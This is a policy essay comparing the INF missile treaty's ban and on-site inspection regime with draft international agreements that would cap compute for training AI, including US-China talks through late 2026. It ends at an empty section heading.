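# Why two-country bans on whole technologies erode, and the lessons for AI

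## The 1987 missile ban and the proposals to ban kinds of AI

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and never have such missiles again. Together they destroyed 2,692. The treaty had no expiry date, but it ended on 2 August 2019, after years of argument over US accusations that Russia had built a missile that violated it.

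The 1987 INF Treaty was the first to reduce nuclear arms instead of setting a ceiling on them, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*, a reference page by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. It did so through a category ban, which forbids a whole class of technology, as opposed to capping its numbers or restricting its use. Fairly detailed proposals now exist for a category ban on AI. They would have the United States and China, and eventually every other country, forbid the training of AI systems beyond a certain scale, and they openly use arms control as a precedent.

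### The missiles and the road to zero

The *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* (1987), or INF Treaty, defines ballistic and cruise missiles by how they travel over most of their flight path. A ballistic missile follows a ballistic trajectory. Its rocket burns for the first few minutes, and then the warhead coasts along an arc. A cruise missile stays up by aerodynamic lift, with wings and an engine that runs throughout the flight. The treaty banned either kind only if it was a weapon carrier launched from the ground, so cruise missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal.

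The treaty divides the banned missiles into two classes, "shorter-range" (500 to 1,000 kilometers) and "intermediate-range" (1,000 to 5,500 kilometers), with separate deadlines for destroying them. The term "INF-range missile" covers both here, since the treaty banned both. During ratification in the spring of 1988, the two sides confirmed that the ban covered missiles with nuclear, conventional or "exotic" warheads.

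Missiles of this range mattered most in Europe. They could not reach the American heartland from the Soviet one, or the reverse, but a Soviet missile could hit any NATO capital on the continent. In early 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a new missile with three warheads that could each strike a separate target. NATO answered in December 1979 with its "dual-track decision" to offer talks and, if they failed, to have the United States station 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe, each with one warhead.

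In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any missiles of this class. The offer appeared lopsided, since the Soviet missiles were already deployed and the American ones were not. Talks opened that October but made no progress, and the Soviet delegation walked out when the first American missiles reached Europe in November 1983. The two foreign ministers agreed in January 1985 to restart negotiations, and over the next three years the negotiators widened the talks from Europe to the whole world and added shorter-range missiles. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the resulting treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

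Christopher Ford, who was an assistant secretary of state when the United States left the treaty, argues in *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (2025) that Moscow accepted a total ban because of NATO's leverage, and that the Soviet Union bargained seriously only once NATO had deployed missiles of its own. The dates fit that reading but do not prove it. The Soviet side first responded to the deployment by staying away from the talks for fourteen months, and the deal came only under Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and wanted better relations for reasons of his own. It is more certain that by 1987 each side had missiles of the same kind to give up and knew fairly well what the other had.

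Each party had to eliminate its shorter-range missiles within 18 months and its intermediate-range missiles within three years, along with their launchers and support equipment, and could not produce or flight-test any afterwards. As Ford points out, research on the banned missiles remained legal as long as it stopped before flight-testing or manufacture, and in 2017 the United States used that freedom to put pressure on Russia.

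The rest of the treaty's life looks like this in outline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 1988 | The treaty enters into force |
| 1 June 1991 | Deadline for destroying the last of the missiles |
| 31 May 2001 | The right to inspect each other's sites runs out; satellites remain |
| 29 July 2014 | The United States publicly finds Russia in violation; Russia rejects the finding the next day and accuses the United States in turn |
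| 4 December 2018 | NATO's foreign ministers back the American finding |
| 1–2 February 2019 | The United States, then Russia, suspends its obligations |
| 2 August 2019 | The American withdrawal takes effect and the treaty ends |

The missile at issue was the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. Meanwhile China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large INF-range missile force. Many of Ford's students see this as a plain failure, in which the Soviets signed and Russia cheated. Ford answers that the SS-20s did disappear and that "20 years of Kremlin compliance isn't nothing". The ban does seem to have worked until 2008, when, by American reckoning, Russia first tested the 9M729 illegally, two decades after the treaty took effect.

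### How a model is trained, and where a limit could go

A missile is a physical object that people can photograph and cut in half, whereas an AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behavior depends on numbers called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. A program, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers. It feeds the model examples, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

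Developers usually do this in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from huge collections of text and other data. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to programming problems. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they find out what a new model can do largely by testing it.

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia that is commonly used as a yardstick, can do about 990 trillion FLOP per second at its peak. A thousand H100s running at half their peak would take a little over three weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

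The two main ways to define what an AI ban covers are a compute threshold and a capability threshold. A compute threshold requires developers to declare training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, or prohibits those runs entirely. A capability threshold depends on what tests show the finished model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws without help.

The capability threshold is closer than a compute threshold to what people fear, and closer to the missile ban, since range is a capability. But a model must be built, at least in part, before anyone can test it. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an inspector can in principle check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. However, compute is only a proxy for ability. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability, and as methods improve,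 the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year.

### The most detailed ban on paper

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide limit on compute, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The fullest version so far, a complete agreement with commentary, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit long worried that advanced AI could escape human control. It is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. They think that could take decades.

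The limits come in three steps:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same steps and a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training, so developers could not get around the main limit simply by continuing to train an older model. The drafters call their numbers best guesses.

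The ban on large training runs would constrain developers immediately. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, four or five times what the agreement would allow. Neither was the strongest model of 2025, so the limit is somewhat below what the field had already reached when they wrote.

They would also control the hardware so that the limits could be checked. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster just under that size, running at half its peak speed, could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where training is prohibited.

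The INF Treaty eliminated the missiles it banned, whereas the draft agreement would freeze AI development but leave existing models in use and chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with its chips intact might manage a quick breakout, developing banned AI soon after leaving or breaking the agreement. They think breakout might take a decade or more if the chips and the factories that make them were gone.

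The other large departure concerns research. The INF Treaty allowed it up to the point of testing, while the AI draft would forbid research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but think it unavoidable, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that rate holds, a fixed compute threshold would not last long without limits on research. An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the treaty starts would take 10^22 a little over four years later, and then nobody would have to report the run.

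The annotated draft also uses a capability threshold, in a sense. It defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can run that test, so the draft presumes that unauthorized development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. In practice, then, the ban depends on compute. Capability matters again in the middle range, where the new international agency could order a pause if a monitored run showed worrying abilities.

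Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that as many other countries as possible would later join. Those two would be the first members of its executive council. The annotated draft instead has a fifteen-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Enforcement against a country that pressed ahead with banned AI work would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting its AI projects.

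The case for such a ban rests on a view of the danger that many people do not share. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least that chance to an "extremely bad" outcome once AI outperforms humans at every task. Most gave lower odds, and someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand will weigh the drawbacks of a halt differently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these are considerable: lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and new powers that governments could abuse. They also wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

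### What governments have said by late 2026

A year later, governments discuss AI risk far more, but they discuss other remedies. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants nations to accept the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, and has promised to pursue a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good ends and be kept from bad actors. Burnham says he fears AI that improves itself without human direction, which is close to MIRI's fear. But his remedy is much milder, because a country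 could honor all four guardrails and still let its companies train models of any size.

In Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that the framework could start with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also repeated an older call for a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up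 guardrails for AI* (2026). That instrument is the closest of these proposals to a treaty on a particular kind of AI, but it concerns weapons, not the general-purpose models that worry MIRI.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a ban, have so far agreed only to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first exchange took place during trade consultations that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give the dialogue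 different names. Beijing calls it an "AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Donald Trump dislikes the term AI. The American name refers to AI in general, not to superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

The U.S.-China talks have little substance so far. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary did not mention such checks, and neither government has said publicly what would count as a reportable incident. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the exchanges were technical and still in progress, with nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

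After Trump and Xi next met, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. He added in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead over China, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding limits only how the two countries use military AI, so both may still build whatever kinds they like.

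In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's calls for coordination and human control are not support for a ban, since they don't commit China to any limit on what its companies may train. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed to ban any class of AI capability, whether defined by compute or by any other measure.

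Any comparison between the two therefore sets a treaty with a full history against a draft that has never been in force. Four parts of the missile treaty have clear counterparts in the draft. The most familiar is inspection. American and Soviet officers visited each other's missile sites, and an AI ban would need some equivalent for chips and data centers. The treaty also needed a definition that could tell a banned missile from aKpermitted one of similar build, and a way to settle accusations, which it never managed to do for the 9M729 missile. Finally, it had to cope with countries that could build the banned missiles but had never signed, of which China became by far the most important.

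## How the missile ban was inspected

The first American inspectors landed in Moscow in July 1988. They had an advantage over those who had policed earlier missile limits, because the INF Treaty was reducing the permitted number to zero. Secretary of State George Shultz had argued the year before that a total ban would be easier to police than an agreed number, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification--With Strategic Arms, Job Gets Tougher*. He was right, though the advantage depends on conditions that the treaty met only in part.

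### Why zero is easier to check than a number

Fetter and Garwin (1989) pointed out in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* that a single sighting of a banned weapon is clear evidence of a violation under a total ban. A sighting usually proves nothing under a cap, because the weapon may be one of the permitted ones.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between checking a total ban and checking a limit. Suppose a country under a total ban hides 20 launchers, and its rival has an independent 10% chance of spotting each one. The chance that the rival misses all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so it has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one, which is enough to prove a breach. Now suppose a treaty allows 100 launchers and the country fields 120. With the same 10% chance for each, the rival can expect to see about 12, but these don't prove a breach because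 they could all belong to the legal 100. To prove one, the rival would have to find 101 launchers and show that it had not counted any twice.

The 88% figure assumes that each launcher's chance of being found is independent of the others. If all 20 launchers sit in one shed, the rival finds either all of them or none, and its chance of finding any falls back to 10%. The rival must also recognize a banned launcher when it sees one, which is harder if a permitted weapon looks very similar.

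Fetter and Garwin gave a second reason to prefer zero. An army with 100 legal launchers has to train crews, test missiles and repair equipment, and it can use that activity to hide illegal launchers or prepare for a sudden breakout. Under a total ban, it would have no excuse for any of this. But a cap can still have part of the first advantage. In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin (1990) proposed marking every permitted weapon with a tag, which turns the cap into a ban on untagged weapons. The 20 extra launchers in the example would have no tags, so finding one would again prove a breach, but someone would have to get close enough to check.

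### What the two sides declared

Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the treaty banned missiles according to their range and had no rules for counting or dismantling nuclear warheads. Each side removed the warheads and guidance systems from its missiles before destroying them, and the treaty did not require it to destroy the warheads. This made the ban less thorough as disarmament but much easier to check, since inspectors never had to establish whether a missile was nuclear.

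Inspectors could not see the range of a parked missile, so in practice they went by its type, which they recognized by its size. In the summer of 1988, US Navy commander John Williams led a team to six Soviet sites, where it picked one missile of each kind at random and measured and weighed it. A Soviet team did the same with the American missiles. Those figures became the standard for every later inspection.

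The bans on production and flight-testing gave each side more chances to catch the other cheating. A flight test is hard to hide from satellites and radars, and few generals would rely on a new missile that had never flown. The treaty also restricted where existing missiles could be while they awaited destruction. According to the text reproduced by NTI, they had to be at listed sites or in transit between them from the start, and no journey could take longer than 25 days.

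Inspection required a list of what each side had, so the two governments exchanged data on every missile, launcher and major piece of support equipment they held on 1 November 1987, with locations. They updated the data when the treaty took effect and every six months afterwards, and reported each missile movement within 48 hours of its completion. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites and the United States 31, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency. Other counts differ slightly, depending on how they define a separate site. The Soviet Union had more sites because it had more missiles and kept them at many small, scattered bases, while the United States used a few large ones.

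### The five kinds of inspection

An on-site inspection is a visit by one party's inspectors to the other's facilities under treaty rules. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American agency, described five kinds about a year into the work, in *The INF Treaty*. Harahan's history and the treaty supply the numbers:

| Kind | Purpose | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared data at the listed sites | 114 American and 31 Soviet inspections in July and August 1988 |
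| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and equipment | 129 American teams sent by mid-1991 |
| Closeout | Confirm that a base no longer had any role with banned missiles | One visit within 60 days of the scheduled closure |
| Short-notice | Return to listed bases, open or closed | Up to 185 inspections by each side over 13 years |
| Portal monitoring | Watch what left one missile factory | Up to 30 resident inspectors on each side, day and night |

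During the baseline inspections the two sides recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items covered by the treaty. They had to build their inspection organizations almost from nothing. Harahan records early American estimates of up to 400 staff and a budget of more than $120 million a year.

Much of the inspectors' later work was watching missiles being destroyed. American crews burned the fuel out of Pershing rocket motors, crushed the casings, and sawed cruise missiles in half. Soviet crews blew up many of their missiles. They also launched 72 SS-20s, which the treaty allowed during its first six months, and a Soviet officer told Lajoie that being launched was the "natural" death of a missile. The inspectors measured each missile beforehand to confirm it was the right one, then returned after the explosion to check that nothing usable remained.

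The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the final count as 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s and 718 shorter-range SS-12s. Soviet crews destroyed the last SS-20s in May 1991 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, within the three-year deadline.

After that, short-notice inspections were meant to deter cheating at the bases. Richter's account and *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history posted by the Federation of American Scientists, explain how they worked. The visiting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the site to be inspected. The team of up to ten flew to a fixed point of entry, such as Moscow or Washington, and named the site between four and 24 hours after landing. The hosts then had one hour to stop any banned item from leaving the site and nine hours to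 get the team there. In the Soviet Union this usually required a military aircraft.

The inspectors then had 24 hours to search. They could look into any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. They brought tape measures, scales and cameras, though their hosts took the pictures. At the end both teams signed a factual report. Inspectors could record an ambiguity, but only governments could judge whether the other side had broken the treaty.

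Each side could make 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Both countries used all 60 of their visits in the first three years. Closed bases could still be inspected, including one in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly going to become a sanatorium.

But the inspectors could go only to places on the list, so they could establish with great certainty what was at a declared base but could not check a forest 50 kilometers away. Lajoie warned that this was not an "anyplace, anytime" system, and said that national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, were far more crucial than inspections.

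The treaty therefore also barred both sides from interfering with the satellites or using concealment to defeat them. For up to three years, each side could ask the other, six times a year, to open the roofs over its long-range mobile missiles at a chosen base and roll the missiles into view. The hosts had six hours to comply and had to leave everything in the open until 12 hours after the request. This was meant to let a satellite confirm that no banned missiles stood among these legal ones.

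### Votkinsk and Magna

That precaution reflected the inspectors' hardest problem. The Soviet Union was giving up the SS-20 but meant to keep building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a range of about 10,500 kilometers. Both missiles traveled in sealed canisters on large trucks. The same factory had assembled both in Votkinsk, a city of 100,000 people near the Urals that was closed to foreigners.

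The missiles inside the canisters were also similar. A large rocket is built in stages, which burn in turn and then fall away. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but their first stages looked alike, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another chapter of the history. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimeters. The treaty allowed a permitted missile to have one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one. American officials worried that the factory might keep making SS-20s and ship them out inside SS-25 canisters.

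The remedy was portal monitoring, in which inspectors live permanently at a factory's gates and check what leaves. Up to 30 Americans could stay at Votkinsk and patrol the perimeter, but they could never enter the plant. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm when a vehicle came out, and an infrared device measured its outline and compared it with the dimensions of an SS-20. Inspectors stopped each railcar that carried a missile, went inside and measured the canister. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have the Soviet side open it.

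Lajoie conceded that smuggling missiles past 30 resident Americans was perhaps not the most likely way to cheat. The United States still wanted to rule it out by scanning every missile railcar with an X-ray machine called CargoScan.

The inspectors' life was dull much of the time. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who arrived in 1991, described 12-hour shifts in a small metal building full of equipment. The inspectors lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask 24 hours ahead if they wanted to leave, and were often refused.

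CargoScan caused the most serious quarrel of the early years, which FAS recounts in detail. The machine was in place by late February 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its operating procedures, its radiation safety and the storage of its images on magnetic tape. They had some reason to be wary, since the machine would show the inside of an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not ban. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered that the treaty and a later memorandum authorized the machine.

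On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out. Peterson's inspectors measured it and asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused, and the two sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building inside the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments discussed the matter. On the evening of 9 March the plant's officials announced they were taking the railcar away and more would leave without a scan. Peterson protested, had photographs taken and invoked his right to have the canister opened, which the Soviet side honored. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection.

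Secretary of State James Baker complained to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. In five days there, the experts settled on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the agreed rules. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March.

The Soviet inspectors had an easier job at Magna, Utah, outside Salt Lake City. The United States did not assemble any missile that resembled a banned one, so for reciprocity the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor the gates of a plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. About 400 to 500 vehicles passed through each week. The inspectors watched every vehicle that left and measured any cargo big enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they had four television cameras, compared with the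 Americans' 28, and a striped pole instead of an infrared scanner.

After the second year, if neither country assembled a lookalike missile for 12 months in a row, each would lose the right to watch the other's factory. So the Soviet post in Utah depended on what the Soviet factory at Votkinsk was making.

The same problem came up outside the factory, because the Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. At these bases, though, the inspectors used the warheads to tell the missiles apart. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons, which an instrument could detect through a closed canister. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that an American team took reference readings from both missiles in the summer of 1989. If a later reading came within 50% of the reference, the inspectors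 accepted the missile as an SS-25. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings.

### What counted as success

Some American critics had doubted the agreement before it was signed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* judged it unlikely to be "verifiable with confidence" and cited a poll in which 65% of Americans did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word.

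Paul Nitze, a veteran arms control negotiator who defended the treaty before the Senate in 1988, claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence", as Podvig and Woolf (2019) quote him in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. He meant that the Soviet Union could not keep a militarily meaningful force of banned missiles for any length of time without a very real chance that the United States would get some sign of it. A few missiles hidden in a barn might escape notice, but they would not change the balance of power. His confidence also rested on the treaty's clear wording, since vague language had caused many earlier disputes.

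By that standard the inspections went well. In December 1988, after about 150 inspections, Lajoie told a Latvian reporter that the Soviet side was fulfilling the treaty "irreproachably". The declared missiles were at their listed locations, and the Soviet Union destroyed them on time.

In March 1990, SS-23s turned up in East Germany. The ban covered the SS-23, a shorter-range missile, and the Soviet Union had reported destroying the last of them the previous October. An American military mission driving there photographed what looked like a battalion of the missiles with East German markings, according to the Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990). Later that month, Soviet officials confirmed that they had sent SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

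The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) lists 72 of these missiles, 24 for each country. The Soviet Union had declared 239, so the Americans had missed nearly a quarter of the combined total. Their inspectors had visited Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1988, but the list did not include missiles belonging to the East German or Czechoslovak army.

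Moscow argued that it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty, to countries that were not parties to it. Washington called this bad faith, arguing that the Soviet Union should have declared and destroyed all its SS-23s. The Soviet position had a legal basis that American negotiators had helped create. As Richter recounts, Moscow had wanted a treaty that would also bind West Germany, which had shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, but the United States had insisted on a two-country agreement. West Germany promised separately to scrap its Pershings, which, unlike the transferred SS-23s, everyone knew about.

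Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, argued in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that American agencies had not even suspected that the missiles were in Eastern Europe, and would have remained "totally in the dark" if the region had not opened up. He also noted that the Soviet Union had raised its declared number of SS-23s from 200 to 239 before the treaty took effect, and that the United States had accepted both figures.

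Hyde was right about the intelligence failure. It is less clear whether the failure broke Nitze's standard, since the 72 shorter-range missiles held by Soviet allies were a small force beside the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed. But they expose a weakness in the argument for a total ban, because a sighting proves a breach only if the ban applies to the weapon's owner, and an SS-23 owned by East Germany was legal. In 1997 the United States was still pressing Bulgaria and Slovakia to scrap the last of these missiles.

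### The design and the thaw

The inspectors worked during the friendliest years of US-Soviet relations, so it is hard to credit the rules alone for their record. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts see the arms treaties of the period as the result of the political change, not its cause. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the treaty "hugely unequal" but say Moscow saw it as in the Soviet interest. If so, the Soviet government had little reason to hide its missiles.

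The inspectors also got past obstacles through goodwill. Soviet officials at first told the Americans that the SS-20 was too unstable outside its canister to remove and measure. They later gave way, and Lajoie's inspectors weighed and measured both stages. At a meeting in May 1988, Shultz and Shevardnadze had to settle the broader question of who could measure what, as Baker and Shevardnadze had to step in over the scanner two years later.

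Some of the inspection system had as much to do with American politics as with Soviet missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued in January 1988 that years of claims about Soviet cheating, many of them from Reagan, had persuaded much of the public that only on-site inspection would be enough. The treaty needed on-site inspection to look better than earlier treaties.

Still, the dispute over the scanner is good evidence that the design of the inspections mattered. When cooperation broke down on 9 March, Peterson used another inspection right to have the first canister opened that evening. The negotiators had provided several overlapping ways to check a railcar, so the Americans could still check them after losing one method for a few weeks. Careful rules helped the Americans most at the factory gates, where they knew what to look for. Away from the listed sites they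 relied on satellites and luck, and the political thaw brought the SS-23s to light.

As far as anyone knows, the inspection system was never tested by a determined attempt to cheat at an inspected site. Inspections had ended seven years before the first 9M729 test that the United States considers illegal.

### The end of inspection rights in 2001

The inspectors left on schedule when the right to inspect ended after only 13 years, which covered three years of destruction and ten of follow-up. Lajoie had expected the post at Votkinsk to become "a rather sleepy night watchman's activity" in the later years. By 31 May 2001 the United States had made 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540.

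The ban continued without inspections. Any party could still call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, where the parties discussed compliance. Americans also remained at Votkinsk for a time under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. But each side now had only its national technical means to check compliance with the INF Treaty.

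A longer inspection period would have helped less than it might seem. Podvig and Woolf observe that the procedures suited the missiles of the 1980s but provided no way to verify the characteristics of new ones. Short-notice inspectors could visit old bases but not missile factories. Portal monitoring applied to plants that assembled certain ballistic missiles, and the 9M729 was a cruise missile. When the United States accused Russia of building it, American officials had no right to visit the places where they thought the evidence was. They probably would not have had that right under the original rules in 1995 either.

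## Whether a ban on AI could be inspected

The negotiators of the INF Treaty kept inspectors out of most factories because each side had secrets there that had nothing to do with the banned missiles. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a general theory of this conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets. The theory helps predict which technologies rivals will let each other inspect. It suggests that they would be reluctant to allow inspections of AI, though less so under some kinds of ban than others.

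### How much inspection rivals can accept

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state, the builder, could make a weapon that another state, the watcher, fears. In each round, the builder can pay for an attempt to arm, which may fail. The watcher may notice the attempt, and can respond by attacking or building up its own arms. Without an agreement, the builder keeps its sites closed and tries to arm. Both states then suffer losses that an agreement would avoid, so the watcher can offer the builder some of what an agreement would save as a reward for staying unarmed.

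The builder will keep its word only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the condition is:

[p + d × (1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, d the chance that the watcher detects an attempt, R the reward for complying, G the gain from being armed instead of punished, and c the cost of trying. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The builder loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then learns of the weapon, or if the attempt fails and the watcher detects it.

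With invented values of a 10% chance of success, a reward of 10, a gain of 65 and a cost of 1, the right side is 5.5. The left side reaches 5.5 only when the watcher has a 50% chance of detecting each attempt. If satellites and spies alone can provide that chance, the two states don't need inspections.

If satellites and spies can't detect cheating well enough to deter it, the builder has to open its sites. But inspectors looking for a banned weapon may also learn where a base is weakly defended or how good the permitted weapons are. With enough access, the watcher would learn so much that it would do better to attack or outbuild the builder than to keep the agreement. Suppose a 50% chance of detection is needed to deter cheating, and the watcher learns too much once access gives a 70% chance. Any level between 50% and 70% would then satisfy both states. If the watcher learns too much at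 40%, no level would. Under Coe and Vaynman's condition, there is no deal when satellites and spies are not enough and the least access that would deter cheating is more than the builder can safely give.

Two of their results are surprising. If inspection revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the builder could allow as much inspection as necessary without risk. And a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. This qualifies George Shultz's argument that a total ban is easier to police.

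Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The first is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect, so the United States had little faith in what it could see from outside. Inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programs but also guarded Saddam's life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping Saddam's opponents. Iraq obstructed visits to these places. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

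Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them, so the naval treaties had no inspections. A limit on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused to accept inspectors. The Admiralty feared they would find that British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

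The closest comparison is the Cold War's INF Treaty, which took two rounds of talks. In the first, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American stealth and radar technology. In the second round, the United States asked for access to a single production site and offered a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Both sides judged the risk of these inspections to be small and signed the treaty.

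The cases fit the theory well, but it is hard to measure the danger of inspection separately from the wish for an agreement. Coe and Vaynman rely on what officials said and wrote about spying, and officials can use spying as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the Soviet leadership concluded in the second round that its military had opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, but a leadership that wanted better relations had reason to reach that conclusion. The Iraqi case is stronger evidence, because Saddam's government had every reason to prove that it had disarmed and still blocked the inspectors.

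### Where missiles, biotechnology and AI fall

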